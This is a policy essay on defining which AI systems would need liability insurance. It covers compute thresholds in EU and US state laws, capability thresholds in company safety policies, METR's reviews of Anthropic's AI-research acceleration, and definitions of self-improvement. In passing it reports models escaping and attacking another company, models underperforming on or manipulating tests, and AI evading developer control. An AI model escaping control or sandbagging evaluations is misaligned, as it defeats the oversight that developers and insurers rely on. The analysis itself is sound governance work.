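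The study describes how a developer's estimate of total training compute improves as the run approaches. Three to twelve months before training, the developer has only a rough idea of the model's size. Two to six weeks before, it confirms the design with small trial runs. In the last days or weeks, it commits the chips and can predict the total with high confidence. The run itself typically takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify regulators when they commit the chips. That would also be a sensible time to ask for proof of insurance, since the main expense still lies ahead and the developer can no longer claim not to know how large the run will be.

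Compute also correlates with capability. Models trained with more operations are better at predicting the next piece of text, a pattern that holds across 231 language models in data the study cites. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. The link to practical skills is looser, since compute gives some idea of a model's average score over many tests but is a poor guide to any single task. An insurer could infer from a very large training run that a model will be strong in general, but not whether it will be good at hacking or AI research.

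### Estimating a training run

A language model reads its training data as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running the model forwards costs about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore

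training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations. This is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and another two trillion tokens would put the model above it. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 42 trillion tokens takes about 1.01 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold of 10^26 that US states use.

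The formula leaves out some of the computation, particularly on long texts, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. For a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active at a time, therefore has the same N as an ordinary model with 100 billion.

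Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It would finish training the smaller model above in under three days and the larger one in about 29. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines for developers.

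According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods' estimates can differ by a factor of two. Either method can easily distinguish a run of 10^24 operations from one of 10^26, but the methods could not settle a dispute over the model at 9 × 10^24, because a hardware estimate might place it on the other side of the EU line.

### The thresholds now in law

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such a model is classed as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties but can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, keeps the original figure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that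 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers on 2 August.

California's SB 53 set the pattern for the American laws. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's RAISE Act originally also set a minimum compute cost of $100 million and covered distilled models. The March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording, as Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315.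 Unlike the other two, it requires an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
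| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Signed, with duties due to begin in 2027 and 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Draft in the US House of Representatives |

All three states reserve their strictest duties for developers with high revenue. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold, so the duty can apply before the model is finished. It counts integer as well as floating-point operations, which stops developers from avoiding the law by changing the number format.

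The 10^26 threshold had little scientific basis. When the Biden administration first used the figure in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for either the European or the American number.

A compute threshold can also be used to limit developers' liability. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a compute cost above $100 million. The developer of such a model would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, if it met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. Hanson's scheme would apply strict liability to systems of this kind, so the same threshold could be used for opposite policies.

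### How many models would need insurance

A fixed line covers more models every year because developers keep increasing the size of their training runs. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will have crossed each line by the end of 2028. They worked in three steps:

1. They projected the total compute available for AI. One estimate had it growing 3.4-fold a year, while past training data suggested 6.3-fold. Giving the first three times the weight of the second produced a rate of about 4.1.
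2. They assigned 40% of this compute to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, research experiments and other uses.
3. They divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The ranges below come from repeated simulations that randomly varied the growth rate and the share taken by the largest model. The research group Epoch AI used a different method in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimated how many notable models would come close to it.

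| Forecast | Models covered | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Above 10^25 by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 (90% interval) |
| Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26 by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 (90% interval) |
| Epoch AI | Above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 30 | about 10 to 80 (scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | Above 10^26 by 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 (scenarios) |
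| Kumar and Manning | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, each year from 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 (90% interval) |

Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. Epoch also counts versions built from the same training run, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, as one model, although an insurer might want a policy for each. But some of the models in Kumar and Manning's forecast will never be on sale in Europe or the United States. Erben and colleagues were much less certain. Their projections of the number of models above 10^25, for three dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

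Epoch AI has also published a list of actual models, which runs to mid-2025. It contains 33 that probably used at least 10^25 operations and mentions 22 more that might have. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The total is consistent with the roughly 30 models Kumar and Manning started from, but the list ends too early to test their figures for 2028. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, which shows how little outsiders know. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to cross the EU line within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it.

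A line that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of new models covered much steadier. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations and the law covered anything within a factor of ten, the line would stand at 5 × 10^25. On Epoch's trend, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would raise the line to 2.3 × 10^26 twelve months later. The law would then no longer cover a model trained with 10^26 operations, even though the model had not changed.

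This suits a regulator who wants to study whatever is new, but it works less well for insurance. A model can do as much damage after a rival trains a bigger one, unless people have learned to defend against it in the meantime. Developers would also find it harder to plan. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories might time their announcements to influence where the line falls.

### Cheaper training

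Better data, designs and training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the EU line. Meanwhile, the largest developers use the compute they save to train still bigger models. A fixed line can therefore include more and more models that are no longer exceptional, while missing new ones as capable as those it was meant to cover.

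How fast training efficiency improves among the largest models is uncertain, because the experiments needed to measure it are prohibitively expensive. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as recent examples of these gains. In 2025 they judged that training runs were still growing faster than efficiency, although they stressed the uncertainty. They also warned that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, which could make a threshold outdated before lawmakers can change it.

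### Reasoning training

Training has several stages, and an operation in one can add far more ability than an operation in another. After pre-training, developers now train models to reason through problems step by step. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, though part of the gain comes from o1 spending longer on each answer.

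Similarly, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier adds a tenth to the original 9 × 10^24 operations for reasoning training, the total is 9.9 × 10^24. The model might now be much better at mathematics and programming, but it is still below the EU line. Erben and colleagues considered the possibility that developers would generally stop enlarging their base models and instead improve existing ones with little extra compute. Compute thresholds would then no longer work as a preventive tool, and thresholds lowered far enough to compensate would cover many ordinary models. In 2025, Erben and colleagues saw no sign of such a shift.

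### Inference compute, tools and teams of models

A developer can also use compute after training. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If the developer used another 9 × 10^24 operations to run it, the model could produce 45 trillion tokens, three times as much text as it was trained on. The developer could then try a very large number of solutions to a problem and keep the best, without changing the training compute figure.

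Tools have a similar effect. Claude Code, for example, gives Anthropic's models access to files and programming tools, which makes them much better at software work without further training. The hardware for this kind of use is growing quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general.

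A threshold for each model also does not account for what several models can do together. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 operations each total 9 × 10^25, but none of them crosses the EU line. One could plan a project, several could write code and another could check the results. However, adding their compute together would exaggerate the danger in many cases, because ten weak models do not necessarily add up to one strong one. It would also bring in a lot of ordinary software that uses several models. Training compute also does not reflect how many copies of a model are running, although a million copies could do far more work and far more harm than one.

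### What to count

Even within training, the total depends on what the rules count. New York counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same wording. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and its preamble includes compute used in activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release.

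According to the joint article by Epoch and the DeepMind writers, the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which one model produces to train another, but Biden's executive order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute. If the developer of the 9 × 10^24 model used an additional quarter on synthetic data, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25 by the AI Act's method, which is above the EU line, but about 9 × 10^24 by the order's method, which is below it.

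Other compute is harder to assign. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and some OpenAI researchers gave such models part of the credit for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The rules discussed in the article did not count the compute used to build reward models. Distillation also raises the question of whether part of the teacher model's compute should count toward the small model's total.

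Erben and colleagues would count all compute that contributes directly to changing the released model's parameters, unless a rule specifically excludes it. They advise against exempting particular techniques because developers would move work into any exempt category, and a chip's records do not separate techniques that run on it at the same time.

### Checking declared and undeclared runs

If insurance costs rise with training compute, developers have a reason to underreport it. Regulators could ask for both the 6ND estimate and the hardware estimate, then compare them with the electricity the run consumed. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that something was wrong. This check would catch only crude cheating, since the EU and US thresholds themselves differ by a factor of ten. It would also miss a developer who adjusted all the figures consistently.

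Cloud companies offer a more independent source. For billing, they record how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. These records give an upper limit on the size of a training run. But a developer can divide the work among several providers, and some developers belong to the same company as their provider or work closely with it. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so EU officials would often need another government's help to obtain the records.

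Undeclared runs are a bigger problem for compulsory insurance, because victims may discover only after an accident that nobody bought a policy. One remedy is to make cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. Another is to keep a register of large computing clusters. Biden's order required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, the size of the 100,000-chip example above. A cluster a fifth as large would not appear on such a register, yet it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five months, well within the usual length of a training run.

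Officials could also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. Epoch AI tested a method of estimating training compute from benchmark scores and found that the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It did not apply the method to reasoning models. An honest developer with an efficient new technique would look the same as one that had hidden half its training compute, so such a result could justify an investigation but not a penalty. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, because employees know more than officials could learn from any of these methods.

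All of this needs staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. If Kumar and Manning are right, between three and nine models per staff member will have crossed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

### Compute as a first filter

Many supporters of compute thresholds accept these weaknesses and defend a narrower use. Erben and colleagues recommend using them to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, and would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 to keep the number manageable. Epoch and the DeepMind writers also think compute could identify which models deserve scrutiny, even if it cannot predict exactly what they can do. Participants in the public consultation described in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* disagreed about what role compute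 thresholds should play.

The defence is persuasive on over-inclusion, since an insurer can charge little for a covered model that it finds harmless. It is less persuasive on under-inclusion, because no insurer will examine a model below the threshold. The case for raising the EU threshold rests largely on the limited capacity of public officials. Private insurers could pay for more assessors out of their premiums, so the threshold for insurance could reasonably be lower than the one for government inspections.

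### Training compute and self-improvement

A model that can do AI research needs to be good at programming, mathematics and planning, and the most capable general models have so far come from very large training runs. The first system to improve itself rapidly would therefore probably belong to a developer that already had a model above the compute threshold, and to that extent the threshold would identify the right companies.

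Training compute is a much weaker guide to what those companies are doing. New York and Illinois both list a model "evading the control" of its developer or user among the catastrophic risks, and both require large developers to assess the dangers of using models internally. But neither state's definition of a frontier model depends on whether anyone has given the model the task of improving itself. A company that uses a model to answer customers' questions would report the same training compute as one that uses the same model to design its successor.

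Successful self-improvement would also make training compute a less informative measure of a model's ability. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations discovers a method that achieves the same ability with a tenth of the compute. Its successor could match it with 2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold. A second discovery of the same size would reduce the figure to 2 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold too. A rule applied to each model separately would require insurance for the first model but not for later ones, just as progress became most dangerous. The secret and enormous innovation in Hanson's scenario could have this effect.

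Much of the work would not count toward the training total anyway. Agents that look for better algorithms write code, run thousands of small experiments and discard most of the results. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, 60% to 70% of AI compute goes to uses other than training released models, including experiments and running models. The amount of compute a developer gives to AI systems doing research would be a more direct warning sign, but the state definitions do not mention it.

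The state laws also apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for many kinds of task, and the EU line covers only general-purpose models. A specialised system that only designed and tested training algorithms could fall outside all of them, however many operations its training took.

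## Drawing the line by measured capability

A capability threshold covers a model because of what it can do, however little compute went into training it. A more efficient successor that fell below the compute threshold would score just as well on a capability test, so its developer would still need insurance. The test could also cover specialised systems for AI research, which the state laws leave out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already include capability thresholds for AI research in their safety policies.

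### Turning a test into a threshold

A capability evaluation becomes a threshold in five steps:

1. Choose a danger, such as a model that could do the work of a company's AI researchers.
2. Choose tasks that stand in for it, such as finding ways to train a small language model faster.
3. Set a pass mark, such as success on half the tasks.
4. Elicit the model's best performance by giving it the tools, time and repeated attempts that a determined user would give it.
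5. Decide whether the model has crossed the line, using the scores and any other evidence.

Elicitation alone can change whether a model passes a capability test. A model that solves a certain kind of programming problem on 10% of its attempts will solve 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of these problems if it gets ten independent attempts and can check its answers. It would fail a 50% pass mark with one attempt but clear it with ten. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

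Chance also affects the result when a test has few tasks. On a test of 40 tasks with a pass mark of 60%, a model whose true success rate is 50% has about a 13% chance of passing, and a model whose true rate is 65% has about a 20% chance of failing.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold usually takes judgement as well as scores. After OpenAI's models escaped and attacked another company in July 2026, outside experts disagreed about whether the models' hacking ability had reached "Critical", the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as "High", the lower level. One expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought Critical might require a more severe break-in, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

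When OpenAI assessed a later model, it concluded from test results and expert opinion that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. That wording favors caution when the evidence is uncertain. An insurance law would also have to specify how to treat uncertain cases. They would need insurance if developers had to show that a model is below the line, but not if the regulator had to show that it is above.

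### The companies' thresholds for AI research

Company policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research group GovAI. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Lawmakers who wanted to require insurance for AI research could therefore start from definitions that developers already apply.

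OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with High capability before releasing it. For a model with Critical capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) set their own thresholds for AI research, and the table compares these with OpenAI's Critical level.

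| Company | Threshold | When a model or company crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical, leading indicator | The model is a superhuman research-scientist agent |
| OpenAI | Critical, lagging indicator | A generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this lasts several months |
| Anthropic | Full substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost |
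| Anthropic | Dramatic acceleration | AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research |
| Google | Acceleration level 1 | AI has been used to speed up development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past |
| Google | Automation level 1 | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

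Three of these thresholds describe an ability, and the other three describe its effect on a company's progress. The difference matters for insurance because an assessor can test an ability on the model itself, but needs the company's records over months or years to find out whether progress has accelerated. Two companies could own identical models and fall on different sides of Google's acceleration threshold if only one had used its model for research. Google expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into its researchers' work than from any single model.

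Anthropic gives the most exact definition of acceleration. If training compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity might speed up progress by much less. Anthropic added this clarification in April 2026, after readers noticed that the earlier wording could refer to either progress or productivity.

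Anthropic also admits that it cannot yet specify in great detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed its thresholds. A voluntary policy can work without that detail, but a developer with a legal duty to insure would need to know in advance which evaluations apply.

### Objections to OpenAI's threshold

The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold comes too late and that nobody can measure it. The leading indicator is a "superhuman" research scientist, but OpenAI does not name a benchmark for it or explain how such a system would differ from today's models, which already outperform people at some narrow tasks. Even with a good test, the indicator would not apply until a model surpassed the best human researchers.

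The lagging indicator allows a lot of progress before anyone has to act. If "several months" means six, a company improving its models at five times the 2024 pace would make two and a half years' worth of progress in that time. The post estimates roughly three years' worth and predicts that the pace will keep rising after it reaches fivefold.

OpenAI also does not define a generational improvement or explain how to compare one release with another. The post argues that probably no one could detect a fivefold acceleration over a few months. As evidence, it cites Epoch AI's estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given pre-training result every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% confidence interval). Much recent progress comes from later stages of training, where researchers measure progress even less precisely.

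This objection is stronger for small accelerations than for large ones. Epoch's interval has a midpoint of about 8 months on a ratio scale, and each end is a factor of about 1.8 away. Comparing two independent estimates of this quality, one from before an acceleration and one from after, gives an uncertainty of a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. A measured fivefold acceleration could then be anything from 2.2-fold to 11-fold, which is still clearly faster than before. A measured doubling could be anything from 0.9-fold to 4.5-fold, so there might have been no acceleration.

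With only a few months of data after the change, both ranges would be wider, and the post could be right about the fivefold threshold. But Anthropic's twofold threshold, which the post mentions for comparison, is even harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but also more false alarms.

The post's complaint about who decides is easier to accept. According to GPT-5.5's documentation, outside organisations helped assess biological risks, hacking and the model's tendency to hide its abilities, but none assessed self-improvement. The post also points to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar protection. The conditions include public acknowledgement and a finding that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, but OpenAI makes that finding itself. A legal insurance requirement could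 not leave either decision to the developer.

### Measuring research ability by the length of tasks

As a replacement, the post proposes a threshold based on the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. METR has people do a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

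p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k = 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The post proposed halting development when the horizon reaches two months, a rough estimate of how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It estimated that the horizon was doubling about every three and a half months, which left roughly two years to prepare.

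A threshold of this kind tolerates a fair amount of error. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, a measurement that is too low by a factor of two delays the insurance requirement by 3.5 months, and one too low by a factor of four delays it by seven. The harder problem is finding tasks that are long enough. If a model solves nearly everything in the set, the results show that its horizon is long but give little idea of how long. Testing a two-month horizon properly would require finding many tasks that each take a person weeks or months and paying people to do them.

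A long task is also not necessarily research, so METR uses other evidence to assess a model's ability to do AI research. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. One was a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another measured how well the model did open-ended research and reported on it.

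METR (2026) then judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, largely because of Mythos 5.2's result in the Speedrun. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Checkable tasks are easy to score, but they cover only part of research. Researchers also have to choose worthwhile questions and recognise which results matter, and these skills are harder to score. A threshold based only on checkable tasks could therefore require insurance for a model that is still a poor researcher.

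### Anthropic's threshold under outside review

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was still much less capable than its human researchers and engineers. The model was therefore below the company's full-substitution threshold, but the evidence on acceleration was less clear.

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public version is consistent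 with an estimate just below two, but its readers would have had little idea how close to two the estimate was.

METR also made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work, which took more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR compared score growth on Anthropic's internal capability index since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

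| Calculation | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

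The threshold of two lies inside the confidence interval, so even this unusually close inspection could not show for certain whether Anthropic had crossed it. The answer depends partly on the policy's wording. Anthropic counts a doubling that it observes or expects, and AI need only be a plausible reason for much of it, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In its share-offering documents that week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The whole interval is far below five, so Anthropic would clearly not have crossed the threshold under OpenAI's fivefold rule.

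Outsiders can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. That is a reasonable concern, but an insurer would need to see the evidence under a confidentiality agreement, and a court might need to see it after an accident.

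METR's other reviews of Anthropic suggest that a company's conclusion can be right even when its evidence is weak:

- METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's February argument that the danger from automated research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support it. In the same month, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.
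- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined a claim in the August report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They did not think the evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.
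- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it did neither. Their finding still matters for insurance. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks certain abilities, an insurer that underestimates those abilities will also underestimate the risk.

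### Testing for an insurance policy

A developer deciding whether to train a model can only forecast its capabilities. It can test unfinished versions during training, but it can't test the finished model until it has paid for the training. Employees may also use the model for research before its release, and rapid self-improvement could begin then, so a test at release would be too late for a policy meant to cover internal research. Google requires a full capability assessment before a new model's first external release, although it also monitors risk at other points in development.

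Test results also depend on the tools assessors supply. A customer who connects a model to better software may get abilities the insurer never saw. Google tries to allow for this by testing models with the extra software and inference compute it expects people to use, but it has to guess what those will be.

An insurance requirement would also leave a developer little reason to find its model's best performance if staying below a pass mark could save it millions in premiums. Google points out that, for AI research, no outside group is likely to try harder than the company itself to get good results from its models. The best evidence is therefore in the developer's own records, which it might prefer not to show an insurer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of Google's policy, objects that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

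The model itself might also underperform on tests. Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. A model can score below its ability but not above it, at least if the tasks are well designed and it has not seen the answers. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one, and errors of this kind leave dangerous models uninsured more often than they force safe ones to be insured.

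Finally, test results soon go out of date. METR published its summary for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. By 23 September, it already considered Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every three and a half months, an insurer that sets an annual premium based on tests at the start of the year could be covering models that handle tasks about eleven times as long by the end of it.

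The obvious remedy is to limit each policy to one version of a model and retest after any important change. Google already reassesses an updated model when it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier finding that its risk was acceptable. But the developer decides which changes are meaningful, and an insurer would probably want to make that decision itself, or at least receive every new version's scores on a short set of tests.

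### Superintelligence as a legal category

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a far more extreme capability threshold. The bill, which the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* calls the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would prohibit a technology that does not yet exist. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the target as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or can destroy humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules.

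As a coverage test, this definition would almost never make a safe project buy insurance, but it would still be nearly useless. No one can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, and comparing it with people across every domain would take an enormous number of tasks. A system that met the definition could also cause losses that no insurer could pay, so the developer would have to buy insurance only when it was no longer any use. But the near misses in Hanson's proposal could involve much weaker systems.

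The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, a system would have them if it could deceive people, change how it works or help someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Two of these abilities resemble conditions in Hanson's formula, but Hanson counts a condition only if it contributed to actual harm, while the bill would ban a system for the ability alone.

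That could cover a lot of existing software. Anthropic already judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A chatbot that plays a bluffing game can deceive a person, and many ordinary programs change their own settings. To use these characteristics in an insurance rule, lawmakers would have to specify how much help, what kind of deception and which self-modifications count, then choose tests and pass marks for each.

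## Drawing the line by self-improvement

A coverage test could also be based on the activity itself, so that any developer using AI to improve AI would have to buy insurance, regardless of its models' scores or how little compute it used. This comes closest to what Hanson wanted to insure, since the foom scenario begins when owners give a system the task of improving itself. But developers have automated parts of their own work for years, and most of this automation is harmless.

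### Five activities and three definitions

Developers do, or hope to do, at least five things that someone could reasonably call self-improvement. They run roughly from harmless to worrying:

1. A tuning program tries different settings for a training run and keeps the best ones.
2. A coding agent finds and fixes a fault in the software that trains the next model.
3. A program writes thousands of versions of an algorithm, times each one and keeps the fastest, which makes training cheaper.
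4. Agents propose research ideas, test them on small models and report the results to human researchers.
5. A system designs its successor, trains it, tests it and puts it to work.

The same model that fixes faults can run experiments if a developer gives it more tools and less supervision, so there is no natural place to draw a line between the two.

Recursive self-improvement, the usual term for this process, has no agreed meaning either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that some definitions would fit almost any technology in human history. Two members of the team, writing for METR, found that people agree only that the term refers to AI capabilities feeding back into better AI. Some use it for any such feedback, others only for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and others only for a process that needs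 no people. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, take the last view and require the AI system to propose, implement, evaluate and integrate changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. Anthropic's definition, as Scientific American reports it, allows a little human input.

| Activity | Any feedback | No human involvement | Self-sustaining acceleration |
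|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning settings | Covered | Covered, if the tuning program counts as AI | Very unlikely |
| Fixing training software | Covered | Not covered if an engineer reviews the fix | Depends on the total effect on research |
| Searching for faster algorithms | Covered | Covered only if the program installs the result itself | Possible for a short time |
| Running experiments | Covered | Not covered while people choose what to pursue | Possible |
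| Building a successor | Covered | Covered | Possible, but not certain |

A rule based on any feedback would cover every serious AI developer and many firms that nobody fears. A rule based on human involvement, read literally, would oddly cover the tuning program but exempt a laboratory whose agents do nearly all the research, as long as one person approves the outcome. If agents propose 1,000 changes a day, a single engineer who must approve each one in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds per change.

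The word "self" creates another loophole. If a company's engineers use a rival's coding agent to build their next model, no system has changed itself or helped build its own successor, but progress speeds up just as much. A developer could also keep two families of models and use each to improve the other. A workable definition would therefore have to cover the use of any AI system to develop any advanced model.

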